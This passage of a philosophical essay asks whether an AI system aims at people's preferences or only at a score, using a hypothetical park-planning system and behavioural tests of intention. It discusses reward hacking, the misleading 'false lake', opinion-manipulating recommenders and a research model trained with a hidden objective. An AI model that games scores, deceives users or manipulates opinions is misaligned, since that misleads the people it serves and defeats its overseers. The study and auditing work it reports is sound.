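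Representatives need some kind of authority, which supporters don't. The represented person doesn't always have to grant it, since parents can speak for small children without being asked. The café owner who lobbies for the woodland because he wants to sell more coffee is using his own right to address the council, so he isn't acting on residents' behalf. He would be if he demanded that the council keep a promise it had made to them, even if they hadn't appointed him and he still only wanted to sell more coffee.

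Edlich and Vandieken also distinguish acting badly on someone's behalf from not acting on that person's behalf at all. A lawyer who signs a foolish contract within her authority still binds her client. But if the client authorised her to sign one particular agreement and she signs another, her signature has no effect. The false lake could be either kind of case. If the city let the system present the plans however it chose, the leaflet is bad work done with the city's authority. If the city authorised it only to present the plans accurately, the system exceeded its authority by drawing the lake.

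They consider the objection that someone like Kyle, who objects when a man racially insults Sarah, is really defending a general rule against racist insults, and that Sarah matters only because she happens to be the victim. They reply that someone defending the rule could stop at "that was wrong", whereas Kyle can demand that the man apologise to Sarah. Similarly, a campaigner takes the residents' side by telling the council that it owes them a new vote, whereas telling it that false advertising is wrong only defends a principle. This reply assumes that moral duties are owed to particular people. Someone who thinks that duties come from general rules could answer that Kyle is also enforcing a second rule, which requires people to apologise to those they insult.

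### When the agent's act counts as yours

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains a stronger relationship, in which one person's action counts as the action of another person or group. When a company's spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has announced something, because it gave her the role and the message and her audience recognises that she is speaking in that role. If she departs from the script, or says the same words to a friend in a bar, the company hasn't announced anything.

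Authority can also leave the proxy a lot of freedom. If you give someone power of attorney to invest your savings as she thinks best, and she buys shares in a shipping firm, you have bought those shares. But as in Anscombe's cases, you did so intentionally only under some descriptions. You meant to have your savings managed, but you may never have heard of the firm. A proxy can also authorise further proxies, so a city council that acts for its citizens could pass part of its power to a committee or, if a machine can hold such a role, to a park system.

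Ludwig excludes some people who act for others, such as a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's property. The guardian acts in the child's name, but the child never authorised her, so if she sells a house we don't say that the child sold it.

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) builds on Ludwig's account but objects to reducing the proxy relationship to the ordinary agency of individuals or groups. Ludwig holds that proxy arrangements need only individuals who create and accept them. Garcia-Godinez replies that a sale through an estate agent consists of two intentional acts, the owner's authorisation and the agent's sale, and that both parties are committed to the same result. The agent is an independent participant, not just a tool. If that's right, the proxy's aims matter more than Ludwig's example of a spokesperson suggests. A system authorised by the city to find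 out which park the residents prefer would not be a proxy if it were committed only to winning votes, because it would not share the city's commitment.

Ludwig's account also has difficulty with people who never agreed to anything. Most residents had no part in setting up the council or choosing the park system. Ludwig answers that people who join an organisation accept its structure and so help to authorise whoever acts for it, much as you can accept a contract without reading the small print. That is convincing for a chess club but less so for a city, many of whose residents were born there or can't afford to leave, and Ludwig sets aside cases in which membership is coerced. If residents haven't authorised the system even indirectly, it is more like the child's guardian. It could pick the park they would love most, because they would love it, but that wouldn't count as the residents picking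 it themselves.

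## Can an AI aim at a preference rather than a score?

The guardian who sells a child's house has aims of her own. She may want the child to be comfortable, or she may just want to finish the paperwork. We have described the estimator as if it also had an aim, to find out what residents prefer. But it is a computer program, and many philosophers doubt that programs have aims of their own. Even if they do, something has to make the estimator's aim about residents' preferences rather than the votes that usually match them.

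### Borrowed aims

A wish for chocolate is about chocolate, and a belief that spring is coming is about spring. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, a term that covers beliefs and wishes as well as intentions. John Searle and Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, distinguished original from derived intentionality. An encyclopedia contains information about volcanoes only because people wrote it for other people to read, so its intentionality is *derived*. Your own thought about a volcano doesn't seem to get its meaning from anyone else, so its intentionality is *original*. As Nanay (2006) explains, Searle held that a computer is like the encyclopedia, because its states get their meaning from the programmer.

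If Searle is right, the park system's aim depends on what people meant its score to stand for. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who argued with Searle for years, illustrated this with a drinks machine. In the United States, inserting a quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state. If a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake, because its owners want it to detect quarters. Suppose somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where standard machines register quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 as American quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but it is now right to accept a quarter-balboa and wrong to accept an American quarter.

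A city and an advertising agency could likewise buy identical copies of a program that maximises votes. The city wants the votes as a guide to what residents like, while the agency sells votes to developers and doesn't care what anyone likes. Both copies draw the false lake. For the city this is a malfunction, like accepting a metal disc, but for the agency the program is working correctly. So the city's copy aims at preferences and the agency's copy aims at the count, but an engineer would have to read the contracts to tell them apart because their code is identical.

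A derived aim therefore determines what counts as a mistake, but it doesn't help the city predict what the program will do. It may also be unclear whose purpose counts, since the company that built the program may have meant it to win votes. Dennett gives priority to the purpose of whoever chose the machine for its current job. If a Panamanian franchise owner chose a vending machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one, but if it arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing. By that rule the city's purpose takes priority over the company's, provided the city has a single purpose. It may not, since half the councillors may have wanted a park that people like and the other half a high vote count to report in the newsletter.

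Some AI researchers would welcome machines whose only aims came from their users. Christiano, in *Implicit consequentialism*, imagines a machine that always acts as its user would instruct. It pursues whatever goals the user has, and because its builders don't give it a separate goal, they can't specify one wrongly. Christiano concedes that such a machine may also be optimising for something internally, in which case we couldn't fully explain its behaviour by the user's intentions.

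Dennett accepted that machines have derived aims, but argued that ours are derived too. Suppose you want to see the year 2401 and can only get there by hibernating in a capsule. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other people's robots. Because you will be asleep, it has to make its own plans, and another robot might talk it out of protecting you. If nothing that people build can have original intentionality, the meaning of the robot's plans comes only from you. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living bodies as survival machines that natural selection designed to carry genes into the future. If the robot's aims derive from yours because you built it to preserve you, then yours derive from your genes.

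This argument is awkward because genes don't want anything and natural selection has no foresight, so Dennett derives real aims from purposes that are only a figure of speech. He takes this to show that original and derived aims were never deeply different. You could equally conclude that the comparison fails, because the robot, unlike us, was built for someone's purpose. Nanay also rejects the argument, on biological grounds. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett establishes neither that human thoughts have only derived content nor that the distinction between original and derived content is empty.

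The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position in between, which matters more for systems that learn. He told Dennett that engineers could build a robot that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The functions they plan for the robot are theirs, but it can acquire its own by learning from its surroundings. On his view, a park system that has learned from thousands of votes might have aims that nobody gave it.

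### What the frog is looking for

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually it catches a fly, but it will also swallow a lead pellet if you toss it one. Some state in the frog's brain triggers the tongue. If that state represents food, the frog has made a mistake about the pellet, but if it represents something small, dark and moving, the frog was right.

The frog case also raises the problem of *distal content*, which is how a state inside an animal can be about something outside it. The fly reflects light, which forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image sets off signals in the frog's brain. The frog's state depends on the light and the image as well as the fly, so we need a reason to say that it's about the fly. The park case has a similar chain. A resident who wants shade prefers the woodland, so she ticks a box. Her tick adds one to the count, which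 the training software turns into a reward. If something inside the system rises and falls with all of these, it could be about any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a state can't simply represent whatever causes it, because then it could never be wrong. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If your idea of a cat represented whatever caused it, it would be about crumpled paper as well as cats, and you wouldn't have made a mistake. Likewise, a park system could never be wrong about what residents want, because anything that triggered its "residents want this" state would become part of what the state meant.

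Dretske used functions to explain how a state can represent something wrongly. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells. A state *represents* something if it has the function of indicating it, even when it fails to. But a state that indicates a distant thing usually also indicates the nearer links in the causal chain. Dretske's example is a sea bacterium whose internal magnets steer it down towards mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacterium can lure it up to its death. The bacterium has then made a mistake if the function of its internal magnets is to indicate low oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic north.

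In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature can represent a distant thing, rather than the nearby signs of it, if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Its state can't then be about any fixed list of signs, because the list keeps growing. On this view, a park system that can only ever receive vote counts doesn't represent preferences. A better candidate would be a system that began with votes, learned to use letters of complaint, and later noticed that people bring folding chairs to the parks they like. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that every animal stops learning when it dies, and its list is then complete. If developers freeze a system before releasing it, its list is complete much earlier.

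Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who appeals to functions, looks at whatever uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system uses the signal from its eyes, and this fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means food. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to explain why frogs still have the mechanism.

To work out what a park-planning system's states are about, we would ask why its mechanism for picking plans has survived. If developers rewarded it with vote counts, it survived because its choices won votes, so its states are about votes. Now suppose the company built 50 versions and kept the one whose finished parks residents enjoyed most. That version survived because it picked plans for parks people liked, so we could say its states are about what people like.

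Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to show what is odd about this approach. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. Those with the mutation enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at things like the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the new state in their brains means that there are fewer snorf this way, and nothing in their brains represents red. Yet these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this description of the kimu. Similarly, a park system's history could make it aim at residents' preferences, even if it still drew a lake whenever it had the chance.

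Karen Neander avoids that result by arguing that a mechanism represents what natural selection shaped it to respond to. The kimu's mechanism responds to red and can't sense snorf, so it represents red. The frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things and can't detect nutrients, so they represent something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, if a system has learned only that green pictures win votes, its states are about greenness.

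### Taking the links apart

Jerry Fodor, one of the sharpest critics of these theories, thought that functions were too indefinite to settle what a state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates his alternative, the *asymmetric dependence* theory, to 1987. Suppose that on dark nights you sometimes mistake a horse for a cow. Horses can make you think "cow" only because cows do. If cows lost that power, horses would lose it too. But if better lighting stopped you from confusing the two animals, cows would still make you think "cow". The dependence runs in only one direction, so your thought is about cows. (*Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* gives the technical version, in which the dependence holds between lawlike connections, not particular events.)

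The estimator's response to votes depends on its response to preferences in this way. If it learns that the developer paid for 200 of the votes, it stops counting them but still responds to what residents say in interviews. The vote-maximiser still pursues the 200 paid votes, and ignores anything residents say in interviews that won't affect the count. On Fodor's theory, then, the estimator's states are about preferences and the vote-maximiser's are about votes, even if both were trained on the same counts.

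Fodor might not have allowed this use of his theory, since he told Dennett that Searle was right about artefacts. The theory itself also has a problem. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that imagining cases in which the dependence runs one way isn't enough, because we have to know whether it does so in actual thinkers. To find this out in the park case, somebody would have to interfere with the system and see what it did.

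The theories can imply different targets for the same system. The table shows what each theory would most naturally imply about the targets of three systems, assuming a city that wants votes only as a guide to what residents like.

| System | Derived from the city's purpose | Dretske | Millikan | Fodor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from vote counts, and draws the lake | Preferences | Count | Count | Count |
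| Learned from vote counts, but now uses a fixed set of other signs to discount misleading votes | Preferences | The set of signs | Count | Preferences |
| The company kept it because residents enjoyed its parks, but it sees only counts and draws the lake | Preferences | Count | Preferences | Count |

Philosophers haven't settled which theory is right, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing. Fodor's theory is probably the most useful to a city, because it depends on what the system would do if votes and preferences differed. Researchers have tested simple agents in roughly this way, for instance by moving a coin in a video game after training. Millikan's theory is more useful for understanding why the system exists and what would count as a malfunction.

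### From functions to goals

A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't pursue a goal. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some AI systems likewise have functions but no goals, while others do have goals, depending on how they learned.

In supervised learning, developers show a system an input, such as a photograph of a panda, and then tell it the correct output. Its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It therefore has to learn which actions pay off later. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

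R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in its new situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a park system spends a week interviewing residents, which wins no votes but puts it in a position to propose a plan worth 620. If it had valued the interviews at 100, and γ is 1, the error is 0 + 620 − 100, or 520. It will value interviews more highly next time, though they earned nothing themselves.

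Butlin thinks that a system has goals if its behaviour comes from learning that is sensitive to such later benefits. If the park system produces one leaflet, receives one score and then starts afresh, it faces what engineers call a bandit problem. Butlin holds that systems that solve such problems generally aren't agents, so this one would have the function of winning votes but no goal. But if developers reward it over the whole process, and it learns to word the trial poll in a way that helps it in the final vote, then it has a goal.

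On Butlin's account, whether a system has goals depends on its history. If developers used supervised learning to train a second system to copy everything the first one does, the copy would therefore draw the same lake but have no goals.

If a system has a goal on Butlin's account, the goal seems to be reward, since that is what its learning promotes. Training on votes might then fail to produce a system that aims at preferences. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a system but doesn't usually become what the system seeks. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The park system could face such a choice between editing the file that records the votes and winning a vote that nobody records. The false lake doesn't show which it would choose. Residents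 really do tick the plaza when they see the lake, so a system that draws it may be seeking votes and be indifferent to the number in the file.

Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to do so. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin and always works in a blue room, there is no obvious reason to expect it to think about reward rather than blue walls.

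Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as very thorough exploration. If the proofs applied to people, and cocaine were rewarding enough, everyone would already be going to great lengths to get it.

Turner's essay is about policy gradient methods, which use reward to adjust how likely a system is to act in certain ways. Even these methods could produce a system that plans for reward, if planning for reward worked well in training. Turner has since come to think reward-seeking is somewhat more likely in language models, which have read about reward before this training begins. If a model already thinks about what will earn reward, training can strengthen that habit. But Turner still predicts that models won't spontaneously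 become reward optimizers.

Butlin and Turner can both be right, because they mean different things by "goal". Butlin means a standard of success that comes from a system's history, while Turner is asking what the trained system would choose. People often confuse the two. In a 2026 talk on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx notes that we expect reward to be both a simple signal that drives learning and something a person tries to achieve. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the idea that all goals can be understood as maximising a reward signal as one of the field's dogmas.

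If Turner is right, training on votes could produce a system that aims at people's preferences. As long as the city's architects drew accurate pictures, a system that worked out what residents liked would have earned about as much reward as one that worked out how they would vote.

### Language models

Butlin argues that a language model isn't an agent if it has only learned to predict the next word of existing texts. Its predictions have no effect on what it reads next during training, so it can't learn to write one thing in order to make another possible. Developers then train many models on ratings of whole answers. Each word in an answer affects the words that follow it, so these models seem to meet Butlin's conditions for agency, at least within an answer. A model would meet them more clearly if it learned to calm an angry user early in a conversation because this led to a better rating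 at the end.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including causal and function-based ones. They find the evidence less conclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act expected of something with desires.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for something like desires in AI models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as though they had a single ranking, and the researchers could partly predict that ranking from the models' internal activity. This is evidence that the choices aren't random, but having a consistent ranking isn't the same as having an aim, since a model may do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The results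 also don't show whether a model that pleases its users represents what they want or only how they will rate it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three uncovered its hidden objective, using methods that included examining its internal activity.

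This model looks much more like the vote-maximiser than the estimator. It apparently used information about the scorer, and it put chocolate in recipes where nobody would want it. But the researchers set out to create such a model, so their experiment shows that a language model can aim at a score, not that ordinary training on ratings makes it do so.

### If aims are only a way of talking

You can predict a chess computer's moves by studying its program, but it's usually easier to assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. He thought that if this method predicts a system well, that is enough for us to say the system has aims. He applied the same test to people, so he didn't regard a machine's aims as less real than ours. Sceptics such as Searle think that people really have aims and that we only talk as if machines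 do, much as a gardener might say that a plant wants more light.

While the architects draw the pictures, you can predict the park system's proposals equally well by assuming either that it wants votes or that it wants to give residents a park they like. Dennett would deny that there must be a hidden fact about which of these it really wants. If both descriptions fitted everything it did and would do, neither would be the true one. Once it draws the lake, only the description on which it wants votes fits. Somebody who shares Dennett's view can also say that the system wanted votes all along, because it would have drawn the lake as soon as the city let it.

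Searle would say that the system never wanted anything. On his view, city officials used a tool that misled residents, and we should look at what the officials intended when they bought it and let it draw its own pictures. Similarly, courts can sometimes hold people responsible for what software does without deciding whether the software intended it.

A sceptic of this kind can say that residents' preferences control what the estimator proposes, even after the developer has bought 200 votes. That isn't true of the vote-maximiser. The sceptic can't say that the estimator acts on those preferences in the full sense, as the waiter acts on his guest's. But he can see that the city shouldn't let the vote-maximiser draw the pictures, even if he doesn't believe that either program wants anything.

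## How can we test which one an agent follows?

The city could run an experiment to find out whether its system's proposals depend on votes or on residents' preferences. It would have to change one without changing the other and see whether the system proposes a different park.

### Guarantee the outcome

Alice waters her plants and they grow. To find out whether she waters them to make them grow, we can ask whether she would still water them if they were certain to grow anyway. If she would stop, she was watering them to make them grow. If she would carry on, she has some other reason, such as liking the time outdoors.

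*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention for AI systems. In the paper's first, informal version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy her car, even if he knew the flames would reach it.

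The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans first, but it would skip that step if somebody had already put them in the machine. It therefore intends to get the beans, though it needs them only for the coffee.

The second version deals with agents that have several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. If we guarantee only the tax deduction, she may still give for the other two reasons. So the second version looks for a set of outcomes that would remove her reason for giving if we guaranteed all of them, but not if we left any out. She intends every outcome in such a set. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but guaranteeing it makes no difference to her choice, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

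The third version accounts for outcomes that happen by chance. Suppose a spy sends signals that steer enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine enters a minefield by chance. The spy wanted that to happen but didn't intentionally cause it, since it would have happened anyway. So in the third version we also identify the circumstances in which we would have to guarantee the outcome, again including only those that are necessary.

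### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues make this exact with a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables and arrows with a formula for each variable. One variable is the agent's decision, at least one is its utility, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. Anything the diagram doesn't explain, such as the weather or a viewer's taste, comes from outside and is treated as random. A *setting* is one complete list of these outside circumstances. A *policy* is a rule that picks the decision based on what the agent can see. An *intervention* replaces one variable's formula and leaves the others unchanged.

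Suppose an agent follows a policy π, and π̂ is an alternative it could have followed. The definition depends on the inequality

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W]

where U is the agent's utility, Y is a set of variables, and W lists the settings in which we fix each of those variables at the value that π would have given it. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got those values for free. The agent intends them if the inequality holds but would fail if we took anything out of Y or W.

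The model has to describe the world as the agent believes it to be. A man who runs over a stranger doesn't intend to kill his uncle, even if the stranger turns out to be his uncle.

### A recommender that wins by matching

Ward and colleagues' main example is an app that recommends programmes. Half of its viewers like comedy and half like drama, and the app knows which each viewer prefers. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. People watch if the programme fits their taste or is addictive, and otherwise switch off. The app gets 1 point if the viewer watches and 0 if not, so it can get a perfect score either by showing people what they like or by showing everyone addictive content.

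Suppose the agent shows people programmes they like. To test whether it intends to match their taste, we have to add a variable to the model, *match*, which is "yes" when the programme fits the viewer's taste. We also need an alternative policy for comparison, such as one that always shows the wrong genre, so that drama lovers get comedies, comedy lovers get dramas, and nobody watches.

A second hypothetical app serves preferences. It gets 1 point if the programme matches the viewer's taste, whether or not the viewer watches it. Both apps show people what they like, so nobody could tell them apart by their recommendations. The table gives each app's expected score if it switched to the wrong genre.

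| What we guarantee | Watch-time maximiser | App that serves preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The viewer watches | 1 | 0 |
| The programme matches | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, it is as if somebody later swaps each programme for one the viewer likes. Both apps score 1 by matching, so a 1 in the table means that the guarantee has removed the app's reason to match. By the definition, the watch-time maximiser therefore intends both to get people to watch and to match their taste. If we guaranteed the match for comedy lovers alone, its score would rise only to 0.5, so it intends the match for both kinds of viewer.

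An app that maximises viewing and an app that serves preferences both intend to give viewers what they like, so asking whether an app has this intention can't tell us which kind it is. But the first matches viewers' tastes only to get them to watch. Once they are sure to watch, it gains nothing by matching, whereas the second still fails at its aim if it shows the wrong genre. To tell them apart, we have to guarantee that people will watch and then see whether the app still matches their taste.

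The answer also depends on the alternative policy. If we compare matching with showing everyone addictive content, the maximiser scores 1 either way, so the inequality holds with nothing fixed and the app doesn't intend the match at all. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an everyday example of the same dependence, in which a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is an equally paid job that would please his parents.

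Ward and colleagues take the comparison with alternatives from this earlier paper, but identify the intended outcome differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first find the variables an agent intends to affect, and then treat the best value the agent thinks possible as the one it intends. Suppose viewers sometimes fall asleep with the app running, and this is the best result for the app, but the app can't bring it about. On the earlier definition, the app intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends people to watch only when they stay awake, because a sleeping viewer would "watch" whatever the app did. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

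Both definitions have trouble with mixed motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies because she values both good grades and the job they will get her. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows, so by their definition she intends only the grades. Similarly, suppose an app gets 1 point for the match and another for watching. Guaranteeing the match also guarantees the watching, so by the definition the app intends only the match. It would also pass the test that exposed the maximiser, since it keeps matching when people are sure to watch. To detect that it also aims for watch-time, you would have to guarantee the match and see whether it still tried to keep people watching, such as by sending notifications at midnight.

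### Incentives and intentions

A city may want to know what a system would be tempted to do before anyone builds it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive* for this purpose. Take every policy that is best for the agent, and ask whether its expected utility would differ if a variable X had the value that some other decision would have given it, with everything else the decision affects left as it is. If the answer is yes for all the best policies, the agent has an incentive to control X. In symbols, for some decision d,

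E[U with X as d would make it] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path of arrows from the decision, through X, to the utility. Their example is an app that recommends posts and scores points for clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the app may have an incentive to change opinions. It might show users posts that make them emotional, because emotional people click more predictably.

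Ward and colleagues prove that intention, as they define it, requires the same path. But an incentive depends on all the best policies, whereas an intention depends on the policy the agent follows. The programme recommender has no incentive to control the match as long as it can show addictive content, since one of its best policies ignores taste. If it has learned to match, though, it intends the match when we compare its policy with the wrong-genre policy. Without addictive content, it would have the incentive as well.

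The diagram can also help us fix the problem. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the app for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the app gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The prediction has to be based on users as they were before they saw the posts. Otherwise, the app could again earn reward by changing their opinions. Armstrong and colleagues' imaginary poll would protect the park vote in much the same way, because it uses how residents would have voted without the system.

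You have to know what affects what to draw the diagram, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If it has a path through residents' opinions, the system might gain a lot by changing them or almost nothing.

### Fixing the vote

The city doesn't know the park system's utility or beliefs, so it can't use the formal definition directly. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we fix that outcome. As before, we mustn't fix anything unnecessary. They acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat stops heating when you light a fire in the room, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. They think the definition fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

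To apply it to the park, suppose architects draw accurate pictures and the woodland has won the trial poll. The city can fix the system's score by promising to credit it with 700 votes in the final vote, whatever it proposes. The city can't fix what residents prefer, but in a simulation it can control what the system learns about their preferences.

| What the city arranges | Vote-maximiser | Estimator | Order-taker |
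|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Woodland | Woodland | Woodland |
| Any plan scores 700 | Any plan | Woodland | Woodland |
| The plaza scores 701 and the others 700 | Plaza | Woodland | Woodland |
| Any plan scores 700, and residents who visited parks of all three kinds preferred the sports ground | Any plan | Sports ground | Woodland |

The second arrangement is the direct counterpart of guaranteeing that people watch, but it may not expose the vote-maximiser. "Any plan" includes the woodland, so the vote-maximiser has nothing to gain by changing and may carry on as before. The city would then mistake it for an estimator. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and formal definitions agree, but they have to assume that the agent always finds the best policy after an intervention and breaks ties in favour of the alternative policy, neither of which is guaranteed in a trained system.

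Adding a single vote for the plaza breaks the tie. A real system might not react to so small a difference, so the city could raise the bonus gradually. The estimator would keep proposing the woodland at any bonus, because the extra votes aren't evidence of what anyone prefers. A system with mixed motives would switch to the plaza at some point, and the bonus at that point would show roughly how many extra votes it takes for the system to give residents a worse park.

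### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the screen, avoids monsters and pits, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

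Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to this result. When the coin is directly in front of the agent, it already has its supposed goal, but it follows the same policy as before. So the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the right. They don't check every combination of outcomes, which the full definition requires, because that isn't feasible.

An agent can also reach the coin without aiming for it. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. A city would likewise need to know how often a system that ignored residents would have proposed the park they prefer. With three plans, such a system could do so a third of the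 time by picking at random.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that might have been running to the right or looking for the wall that the coin always stood beside. To test this, they built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which is strong evidence that it wasn't looking for the wall.

The agents learned to go for the coin when training separated it from the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere too. The nearest equivalent for the park would be to score the system occasionally on what residents think of the finished park after using it for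 a year.

A system may also fail because it lacks skill, as an estimator with a bad observation model does. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed routine. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a program heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For a program that had memorised one route and got lost when it started somewhere new, the probability was about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals and their probabilities, which is easy to write for squares on a grid but very hard for a language model.

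Researchers can look inside a language model for the missing knowledge. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) concerns messages whose senders wanted something other than the feedback that models tend to offer. A model's internal activity could encode what the sender meant even when its reply didn't reflect it. The more the researchers strengthened the relevant pattern of activity, the further the replies moved towards what the sender wanted. So the information was present and could have controlled the reply. However, an obvious way of finding the pattern didn't work, so failing to find it would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

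### Rewriting GPT-4's prompts

Ward and colleagues also tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They gave it a message, rewrote the message to say that some outcome had already happened, and compared the replies. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

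In another example, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple, so it intended the user to say "banana" and had no such intention about "apple". When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana".

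The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour when the user already had that knowledge.

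Ward and colleagues give two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as the driver didn't know the stranger was his uncle. In that case it never intended to teach anyone to make explosives, and the verdict is wrong. But the verdict may be right if GPT-4 knew all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

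On either explanation, the added sentence not only guaranteed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 believed or gave weight to, so the two replies came from what were in effect different agents. As a control, the researchers could have the user mention C-4 but deny knowing how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the cause would be the mention of C-4 and not the guarantee. In the park test, the city should similarly compare its promise of 700 votes with a message of the same length that mentions votes but promises nothing.

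Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning instead of its circumstances. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 396 cases in which a model faced one decision but was given part of the written reasoning from another, which had led to a different action. On average, the model gave the action that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, and its own original action 13% to 17%. The written reasoning therefore affects the model's choice, though its influence weakens as the model comes to favour one action more strongly. If we gave the park system a page of reasoning about votes, we might learn that such reasoning can control its choice, but not whether the system would reason that way unprompted.

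### Training in a false belief

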